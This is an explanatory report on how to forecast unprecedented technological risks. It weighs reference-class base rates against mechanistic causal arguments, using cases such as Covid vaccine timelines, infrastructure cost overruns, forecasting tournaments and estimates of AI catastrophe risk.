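# When mechanistic arguments beat base rates in forecasting unprecedented technological risks

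## Forecasting a technology that has no precedent

Governments, insurers and researchers often have to judge the dangers of a new technology before anyone has seen it work or fail. They can estimate the probability of an outcome in two main ways. One is to find similar past cases and count how often the outcome followed. The other is to set out the causal steps that would have to occur and judge how likely each one is. The two methods tend to agree about familiar events, because the causes have already produced a record to count. They can disagree sharply about an event that has never happened, and a forecaster must then decide which to trust more. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and genetically engineered organisms all raised this problem, and advanced artificial intelligence raises it now.

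### Two forecasts of one vaccine

In the spring of 2020, there was no proven vaccine against any coronavirus that infects people. Forecasters used both base rates and mechanistic arguments to predict how soon one might arrive.

Base-rate forecasts for a Covid-19 vaccine were pessimistic. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) found that vaccine projects under way between 1998 and 2009 took an average of 10.71 years, counting from the laboratory and animal work that precedes human trials. In *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (April 2020), Akpan noted that the fastest vaccine yet developed, for mumps, took four years from the collection of viral samples to its licence in 1967. If the past was any guide, Akpan concluded, the world would wait more than a year and probably longer. Good Judgment Inc. runs a network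 of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts in scored tournaments were among the most accurate. In late May the company put the chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021 at 9%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020).

Dattani (2020), a forecaster writing in the online magazine UnHerd, reasoned from causes and expected a vaccine much sooner. Most patients cleared the virus, so a vaccine could probably prime the same immune response. The virus mutated slowly, so one vaccine would probably work against several strains. Scientists had shared the genome quickly, funding was growing rapidly, and developers were running trial phases in parallel. Vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed for animals. Dattani therefore told friends in May to expect emergency authorisation by the end of the year. In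 August Dattani published a fuller forecast with optimistic, middle and pessimistic timelines, and thought the United States would most likely have doses for 25 million people around February 2021. *Rapid development and deployment of high‐volume vaccines for pandemic response*, from June 2020, put conventional development at 8 to 14 years, but estimated that emergency regulatory procedures could cut the laboratory and clinical stages to between 0.8 and 1.5 years if recruitment and testing went quickly.

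Britain had approved a vaccine by 4 December. The causal forecast was right, but a single case picked after the result was known is weak evidence about the two methods in general. The two camps also did not differ purely in method. Akpan gave causal reasons for caution too: some early vaccines against SARS, a related virus, had made the disease worse in experiments, and nearly thirty years of work on genetic vaccines had not produced one that worked in people. Dattani offers only a "hunch" that the superforecasters anchored on peacetime averages and on experts who were trying to manage expectations.

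### The terms

A **reference class** is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the new case to learn from, such as the vaccine projects in Pronker and colleagues' database. The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred in that class. No vaccine on record had taken less than four years, so the base rate of vaccines finished within one year was zero. **Reference-class forecasting** uses the base rate of a chosen class as the forecast or as a starting point.

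A base rate of zero, taken literally, implies that an unprecedented event can never happen. Forecasters therefore turn it into a nonzero **prior**, the probability they assign before considering the evidence in question. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works through the oldest method, Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of N days. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the chance of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For an event that has never happened in N tries, the chance on the next try is 1/(N + 2).

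Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and as cheaply. Counting each year since 1956 as a failed try gave a probability of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. But applied in 1956, when the field was founded, the same rule would have given an even chance of success in the first year. Davidson instead used much lower starting values, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and got a central estimate of 8% for the same period, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. When the record contains no successes, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

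New evidence moves a prior by its **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Dattani puts the superforecasters' average for the vaccine at 5% in May, 70% in September and 98% in December. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 70% is 7 to 3, so the summer's news would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 44 to justify the first jump. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 5% should see at most a one in fourteen chance of ever reaching 70%. Starting from Good Judgment's 9%, the limit is about one in eight. The summer may have brought a real surprise, but it seems more likely that the May figures were too low, because the news was largely what the causal argument had led people to expect. The disease stayed common enough for trials to measure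 protection, and early results were fairly promising.

A **mechanistic argument** is a forecast derived from a stated chain of causes rather than from how often similar outcomes occurred. Each step in the chain is a **link** that can be tested separately. For the vaccine, the links included an immune response in volunteers, protection against the disease, approval and manufacture. An **omitted pathway** is a real way for the outcome to happen, or fail to happen, that a causal model leaves out. Forecasters omitted a pathway to early success if they assumed that trial phases would run only in sequence, and a pathway to failure if they never considered that a vaccine might worsen the disease.

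**Trend extrapolation**, a third method, continues a measured series. The usual example is Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call extrapolation a non-causal model because people can extend the line without knowing what drives it. This also makes it hard to test, since a bare trend has no stated assumptions to check. They suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. Moore's law does well on this test, provided something like a free market survives. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a coming technological revolution, based on the spacing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, does poorly because climate or coal deposits could easily have shifted those dates.

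### Why "inside view" and "outside view" cause trouble

Much of the literature calls reasoning from causes the "inside view" and counting past cases the "outside view". The terms were fairly clear at first. *Inside vs. outside view*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, illustrates them with a team designing a school curriculum. A forecaster can predict how long the work will take by studying this team and its curriculum (the inside view) or by looking up how long earlier teams took (the outside view).

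Both terms then took on more meanings. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists what people called the "outside view" and the "inside view" in hundreds of conversations. The table shows both lists.

| Called "outside view" | Called "inside view" |
|---|---|
| Reference-class forecasting | A detailed model of how the parts work |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for choosing that trend |
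| Deferring to many people, as in surveys or markets | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| Averaging several methods, with weights set by intuition | Having any model at all |
| Correcting for a suspected bias | Drawing on subject expertise |
| Stating a prior, even one from raw intuition | Intuition after imagining the case in detail |
| Distrusting a claim because it sounds strange | |
| Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines model |

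Cotra's 2020 model is hard to label as either an inside or an outside view. It treats computing power as the main bottleneck to AI, uses the human brain to estimate how much a transformative system would need, and projects when developers will have that much. The claim about the bottleneck is mechanistic, while the projection extends trends. Kokotajlo remarks that the model looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, but like an outside view compared with simply deferring to the head of an AI company. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) classifies it only as an inside view.

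Kokotajlo's more serious complaint is that the term "outside view" can lend a claim credibility it hasn't earned. Reference-class forecasting has evidence behind it, and a person who merely finds a claim weird can invoke that evidence by saying "on the outside view". Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. *Taboo "Outside View"* proposes dropping the term, which one reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought far too absolute. That reviewer would simply have people ask each other what they mean. Another would keep both "outside view" and "inside view", because the first covers ways of looking at patterns and the second covers ways of looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo found the first reviewer's advice sensible but stood by the original proposal.

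The second reviewer has a point about the broad grouping. But anyone checking a forecast needs to know which procedure produced it, and the term "outside view" does not specify one. From here on, this report uses "reference-class forecasting" instead of "outside view" and "mechanistic argument" instead of "inside view".

### Feasibility, timing and harm

Forecasting a new technology involves three separate questions: whether people can build it (feasibility), when they will (timing), and how much damage will follow (harm). A method can do well on one and badly on another.

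Mechanistic arguments work best for judging whether a technology is feasible, when they rest on well-tested laws. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Base rates help little with such questions, because a technology that nobody has yet built has zero past successes whether it is impossible or a month away.

Timing depends on money, staff, regulators and luck, which causal arguments rarely cover in full. The timelines of past projects reflect all of these factors, including unplanned delays, so a reference class is often more informative about dates. It can still mislead when conditions change, as they did in 2020.

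Harm depends on how widely people use a technology and how society responds, so even a correct account of how the technology works leaves much uncertain. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after they began to adopt it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so software may not follow the same delay.

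Failing to separate the questions can hide where people disagree. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who differed sharply about AI and had them work on their differences for eight weeks. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, ended with a median 0.12% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, ended at 20%. Yet the two groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, which the sceptics put at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Their estimates were also close for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. A good part of their apparent disagreement about harm was about timing.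 The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

The two methods did not divide neatly between the groups either. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, but also appealed to the historical pattern that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In the vaccine case, the causal argument supported the more optimistic forecast.

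### What "unprecedented" means

An unprecedented outcome has no past instances, but its parts may have many. When Moderna was developing its Covid vaccine, no vaccine of that genetic type had yet worked against a human disease. Forecasters could still draw on the type's consistent success in animals and on vaccine makers' long experience of clinical trials.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes fault tree analysis, a formal method nuclear engineers use to study how a reactor could fail. The analyst starts with an undesired event, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. The analyst can then use records of component failures to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Suppose core damage requires two pumps to fail in the same year, and records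 of similar pumps put the chance of each failure at 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000 a year. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would stop both pumps, an analyst who leaves it out has missed a pathway ten times as probable as the one in the calculation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point. A calculated probability is the probability of the outcome given that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an outcome X, with A standing for "the argument is sound", is

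P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw, then the total risk may well depend mostly on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed, which the calculation doesn't estimate. "Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The warning applies equally to causal arguments that a technology is safe and to causal arguments that it is deadly.

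Engineers are familiar with a reactor's parts and broadly know how they fit together. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that people disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of their key parameters.

### Four views on which method should lead

Some forecasters start from the frequency in the best available reference class and let causal arguments move it only a little, citing evidence from forecasting tournaments. Others think that for a truly new technology, a causal account with testable links is a better guide than any count of past cases, not least because people cannot agree on which cases to include. A third group combines the methods, either by using causal evidence to revise a base-rate prior or by weighing separate estimates against each other. A fourth group gives no number. Some in this group argue that nobody can yet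 conceive of some of the relevant events, a condition that *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls "radical uncertainty". Others agree with Sarma and colleagues that planners do better to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios than to argue over exact probabilities.

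## The case for starting from base rates

People who start from base rates argue that past outcomes already reflect every cause at work, including causes nobody would have thought to list. A forecast based on them therefore has no omitted pathways, as long as the new case is like the old ones. Most of the evidence for this view comes from fields with plenty of outcomes to count, such as construction and politics.

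### The curriculum that took eight years

The curriculum team in the EA Forum entry's example was real. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people make overly optimistic forecasts because they treat each problem as unique and anchor on their own plans. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints their example.

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a team in Israel were writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long other teams had taken from the same stage when writing a new curriculum from nothing. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought Kahneman's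 team slightly below average in resources and potential. The team stopped discussing the forecast and finished about eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, adds that schools rarely used the course.

The expert knew about the other teams and had still written down an estimate of 30 months or less. This is one striking story, and its figures come from one person's memory, but it shows how easily people ignore a relevant record they already have. Kahneman and Lovallo made a much broader claim. They called it obvious that the outside view will usually be more realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. Freitas-Groff quotes that line in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to support using reference classes for AI risk.

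### Budgets for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure that places a new project within the whole distribution of past outcomes. The table gives his figures for transport projects. An overrun is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the estimate, after inflation. The last two columns show how much planners should add to their estimate to have a given chance of staying within budget.

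| Project type | Average overrun | Add for a 50% chance | Add for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

The promoters of a new tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup instead adjusted the base cost using the overruns on past rail projects. They estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

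Flyvbjerg argues that bad data and poor models cannot explain the overruns. Such errors would average close to zero and shrink as methods improved, but the average error was well above zero, and estimates did not improve over the 70 years of his data. He attributes the overruns to optimism and to planners who deliberately quote low figures to win funding.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 British transport projects approved after the change and finished before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%, against 38% in a government-commissioned review of 50 earlier projects. British planners had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did so. Park compared these with 68 American projects that did not use the method, whose planners had aimed for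 a 70% chance. Only 53% of those projects stayed within budget.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The earlier 38% comes from a different set of projects, because the government had not kept the old records. Park's sample also leaves out cancelled projects and cost increases during planning. More importantly, the correction made budgets less biased on average but did not make individual projects easier to predict. The British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. The standard deviation for roads alone was also about 40, compared with 30 in Flyvbjerg's older data.

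The method did not help the few privately financed projects. Their average overrun rose from 1% to 9%, though the samples contained only 11 projects before the change and 8 after it. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to quote low figures even before the change. The large gains came where forecasters had erred in the same direction for decades. It is less clear which way people tend to err when they forecast the dangers of a new technology, and therefore what bias a similar correction would remove.

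Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than anything on record, and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. But most projects that seem unprecedented to their planners resemble ones that others have done. When Kahneman's team set out to write its first curriculum, other teams had already written theirs. Defenders of base rates suspect that many forecasters who call a technology unprecedented are also overlooking earlier cases.

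### Two studies of political forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well experts predict political and economic events. His first study, which ran from 1987 to 2003, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*).

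Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Experts who applied one big idea to many areas, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than random guessing. Those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, whom he called foxes, did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rules.

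This is good evidence against trusting a confident expert with a single theory. It is weaker evidence for reference classes, because predicting more of the same is trend extrapolation and doesn't use a set of similar cases. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that the study was not designed to get people's best forecasts, since the experts were anonymous and there was no public competition.

The second study was a contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, in which five teams forecast world events from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and produced the first superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers the first two years, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Some people forecast consistently better than others,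 so the results were not just luck.

The Good Judgment Project gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers about an hour of training, which made their forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. Trained forecasters also marked which of the ten principles taught in the training they had used in explaining a forecast. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that only the use of comparison classes, which this report calls reference classes, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy.

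Kokotajlo worries that questions with a good reference class may be easier, which would make the people who used one look more skilled than they were. The data were also a problem, since people often misremember how they reached a judgment. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, called the earlier evidence "far from decisive" and tried to improve on it by training a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. In one of their examples, about whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about the leader's craving for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017.

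Forecasters who used more comparison classes were more accurate. The correlation was 0.32 in the Good Judgment data and 0.18 in a separate 2019 tournament, which corresponds to roughly 10% and 3% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy relative to other people's forecasts on the same questions, which largely addresses Kokotajlo's worry. However, the program relied on words such as "year", "last" and "average", so it probably also picked up people extending a trend. The correlation also does not show that comparison classes made anyone more accurate, because good forecasters may have several good habits. Weighing conflicting arguments predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.20.

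In the first year of the project's experiments, some volunteers learned about base rates and probability, while others learned to think through scenarios, including the main causes at work. The first group beat the untrained volunteers by 10% and the second by 11%. Tetlock advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting cautiously for the details of the case. The tournament evidence fits this advice better than it fits a rule of using base rates alone.

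### What the tournaments could not test

Most tournament questions were about geopolitics. Of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament, 70% concerned politics and international relations and only 4% technology. One of the technology questions was whether Telecom Italia would announce a deal with another company. The questions stayed open for 97 days on average. Kokotajlo notes that questions in the earlier tournament were mostly about events between a month and a year away. In Tetlock's expert study, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years out.

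A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers also picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasts of technological catastrophe usually lie outside that range, and scores provide very little evidence of their accuracy. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it 0.01% both get nearly perfect scores. The 1% forecasts would look clearly too high only after about 300 such questions without a single event.

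Kokotajlo thinks the lessons probably carry over anyway, because they look like general habits of good reasoning and because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. Freitas-Groff argues similarly that the best approach to a new problem is one that has worked where people could check the results. This is a reference-class argument with forecasting problems as the cases, so its strength depends on how similar a question about next year's elections is to one about a technology that does not exist yet. The superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that it is fairly easy to predict falling prices for computer hardware but very difficult to predict the appearance of new technologies.

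Still, the tournaments did not test mechanistic arguments about distant catastrophes, so their results do not support those arguments either. A defender of base rates can reasonably say that a method with a record on easier questions deserves more initial trust than a method with no record.

### Getting a number from a record with no disasters

Laplace's rule of 1/(n + 2) is one case of a more general formula. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about an unknown rate with a Beta prior, written Beta(a, b). It has the same effect as having already seen a disasters and b safe cases. After n real cases without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in the next case is

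a / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule uses a Beta(1, 1) prior. Another common choice is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is like having seen half a disaster and half a safe case, and gives 0.5/(n + 1). The table compares both with a more sceptical prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), which starts from a 1% chance of disaster.

| Safe cases so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.09% |
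| 80 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A longer safe record lowers every estimate but does not make them agree. After 80 safe cases the highest estimate is still about a hundred times the lowest, because for large n each estimate is close to a/n, and the forecaster made up a. The first two priors also give an even chance on the first try, a flaw Davidson found when applying Laplace's rule to AGI.

The answer depends just as much on what the forecaster counts. Suppose 80 past inventions looked dangerous enough to threaten humanity but caused no disaster, and they fall into 10 categories of eight. Under Laplace's rule, the next invention has a 1.2% chance of disaster and the next category has an 8.3% chance. These figures are roughly consistent if the next category also contains eight inventions, because the invention count then implies about a 9% chance that at least one of them is disastrous. The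 forecaster therefore has to decide whether the new technology counts as one more invention or a new category, and the safe record doesn't show which is right.

Freitas-Groff used real, though subjective, lists of threatening inventions and categories of them to estimate the chance of human extinction. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimates ranged from 0.61% to 6.33%. Freitas-Groff says these figures depend heavily on the prior because nobody has observed a human extinction. Even a 0.61% chance of extinction from each threatening invention would be a very serious risk, so a forecaster who starts from base rates may still have reason to worry.

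The record is better at ruling out high rates. Freitas-Groff also calculated the true rate above which there would be less than a 1% chance of getting this far without an extinction. The threshold was 5.53% on the longest list and 48.7% on the shortest, which correspond to about 80 and 7 cases. A long safe record is therefore good evidence against the claim that one threatening invention in five ends in extinction, but it is almost no help in telling whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

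### Survivorship

All these calculations assume that a disaster would have shown up in the record. Survivorship bias arises when cases drop out of a record because of how they ended. If Kahneman's expert had recalled only the teams that finished, the forecast would have left out the 40% that gave up. Forecasters can fix this by looking for the missing cases, but no one could have recorded a human extinction. People who look back will find no extinction in the record, however dangerous their past inventions were.

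The disagreement is about whether survival is evidence that threatening inventions carry a low risk of extinction. If each invention had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the probability of surviving 80 of them would be about 0.02%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 92%. Treated as ordinary evidence, survival therefore favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of about 4,200. But if forecasters must take their survival as given, because they could not otherwise make a forecast, its probability is 1 at either level of risk. The likelihood ratio is then also 1, and the safe record is not evidence for the lower risk.

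One reply to the objection that only survivors can look back on a safe record uses the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but would still be right to suspect that the squad meant to miss. Even before the shots, the prisoner could have worked out that survival would be much more likely if it did, and that reasoning still holds afterwards. Someone in 1900 could likewise have predicted that humanity would probably not last long if powerful inventions were very deadly. Those who accept the objection answer that if many civilisations exist, some will survive even at high risk, and only they will look back on a safe record. Philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from the fact of their own existence.

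A more practical reply is to count disasters that leave witnesses, which avoids the survivorship problem. A technology that could kill everyone could often kill a million people too, so if past inventions had carried a high risk of extinction, there should be many very large disasters and near misses on record. Forecasters can use the number of these events to judge how likely something worse would have been. This reply is weakest for technologies that would either do little harm or kill everyone, with nothing in between. To identify such a technology, forecasters have to understand how it would cause harm, which they can't learn from a count of past cases.

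## The case for starting from mechanism

A base rate predicts well only if the new case works like the old ones. To check that, a forecaster has to ask what produces the outcome, which is already causal reasoning. People who start from mechanism conclude that the causal account should come first. They would trust a base rate when that account shows the same causes are still at work, but not when the causes have changed.

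### The broken leg

The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who defended statistical rules. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' judgments with predictions from simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly every study. But Meehl also imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should drop the formula and predict that the professor will stay home.

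The formula fails because broken legs are too rare to appear in its data. The observer doesn't need data on cinema-goers with broken legs, because anyone who knows how a broken leg affects a person can work out the result.

But people are too quick to think they have found a broken leg. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who could override a formula found too many exceptions, and so did worse than the formula alone. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas clearly beat clinicians in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the analysis, while clinicians clearly beat formulas in 6% to 16%.

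Suppose a formula answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten. Someone who overrides it in more than a fifth of cases will do worse than the formula, even if they catch all its errors, because they must reverse more right answers than wrong ones.

The broken-leg example therefore justifies departing from the base rate only in narrow cases. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it nearly always keeps a person at home. Most supposed exceptions, such as a project team's unusual talent, are hard to verify and have a modest effect. The emergency funding and overlapping trial phases of 2020 were closer to a broken leg, because anyone could confirm them and they directly affected the steps that had slowed earlier vaccines.

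### Every case belongs to many classes

Meehl's observer started with a good formula, but a forecaster assessing a new technology must first decide which past cases to count, and different choices give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek illustrates it with his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between those groups. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as those that define it as frequency.

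The choice of reference class can matter a great deal. Ove Arup treated the Edinburgh tram as a rail project and estimated that a £400 million budget would have an 80% chance of being enough. But trams also run along streets, and Flyvbjerg's figures for roads would have given £337 million for the same chance.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's remedy was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but several classes often qualify. For example, there may be good records for a patient's age group and for people with the same diet, but none for people who match the patient on both. And a class narrow enough to fit a truly new technology contains only that technology.

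Causal knowledge helps with part of this problem. We can drop the vowels from Hájek's list without data, because no plausible process connects the spelling of a surname to the age at which someone dies. Smoking stays on the list because it damages the lungs and arteries. "Similar enough to learn from" therefore means similar in the features that produce the outcome, and someone has to know or guess what those features are. A defender of base rates can accept this and still object that using causal judgment to choose a class is a much smaller step than using it to produce the forecast.

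### Cases that seem to fit no class

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued over that step on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to serve as a comparison. A reference class works when it is obvious, as it was for Kahneman's curriculum team, but someone who already has an answer in mind will tend to pick cases that suit it. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested collecting predictions of events that forecasters had called unlike anything before, and checking how many came true and how late. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should prefer that class to predictions about technology, or to predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that causal intuition is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it.

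Yudkowsky made the fuller case in a LessWrong post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. It starts with students who expect to finish their homework ten days early but repeatedly finish one day early. Yudkowsky agrees that a forecaster should predict one day early for the next assignment and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different, because there are many past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces act in all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many.

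Self-improving AI is different, as Yudkowsky shows by comparing the reference classes people had proposed for it. The LessWrong user taw had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson had grouped it with the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that after the next such change the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could as easily have grouped it with the origin of life and the first human design, and concluded that people who expect things to continue much as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and objects most to people who name a class and then treat any further argument as a sign of bias.

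In the comments, Hanson called it unfair to portray him as trying to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He also described the disagreement in a better way, saying that everyone reasons with abstractions and the issue is how well tested they are. Reference classes usually rest on surface features that people have found useful before, while causal accounts rest on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Hanson wanted to see how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked as tools for prediction.

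That is a fair demand. The homework studies support counting when there are many close cases, but they don't test how well causal reasoning does when there are none, and both methods may do badly there. Yudkowsky proposes using causes only to make weak, vague predictions about the general direction of events. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he admits that picturing specific scenarios can itself bias a forecaster, and says he would rather use the outcomes of a hundred planets in our situation if anyone had them. But vague predictions are hard to score, so it is difficult to learn from experience whether the method works.

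### Building a forecast link by link

A mechanistic argument can be quite exact. Suppose a company plans to ship a new liquid fuel by sea, and an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a tanker will explode in port in its first year. No tanker has carried this fuel before, but the insurer can list the steps that would lead to an explosion and look for evidence on each.

| Link | Possible evidence | Chance, given the links before it |
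|---|---|---|
| Fuel leaks in port | Records of similar valves and hoses | 1 in 50 |
| The leak forms a cloud of vapour | Test spills | 1 in 10 |
| Something ignites the cloud | Ignition tests and a survey of the port | 1 in 5 |

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the three:

P(leak, cloud and ignition) = P(leak) × P(cloud | leak) × P(ignition | leak and cloud)

This comes to 1 in 2,500. The insurer then adds other routes to the same outcome. If the chance of a collision that breaches the tank is 1 in 5,000, and half of such breaches would cause an explosion, this second route adds 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1 in 2,000.

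The last column must contain conditional probabilities. Vapour gathers mostly in still air, which may also keep it close to the engines on the dock. Suppose that only 1 leak in 20 would meet a spark, averaged over all weather. Using that figure for the last link would put the probability of the first route at 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the correct value.

Defenders of this method like it partly because people can check it before an explosion happens. An engineer who doubts the forecast can say which number looks wrong and propose a test, whereas two people who have chosen different reference classes may have nothing to test. The chain also helps the company decide what to fix. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same structure for a much larger question when he multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

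### How chains mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, for a combined chance of 1 in 64, or about 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this estimate to show how splitting an event into many stages can make almost anything look improbable. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

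Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people forget to condition each stage on the earlier ones. A candidate who has already won four surprising victories is stronger than the forecaster believed at the start, so the later stages should get much higher probabilities. That is hard to do in advance, because imagining a surprise moves people less than seeing it happen. Forecasters may also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. And people avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95%, the chance that all ten happen is 60%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% will get 11%.

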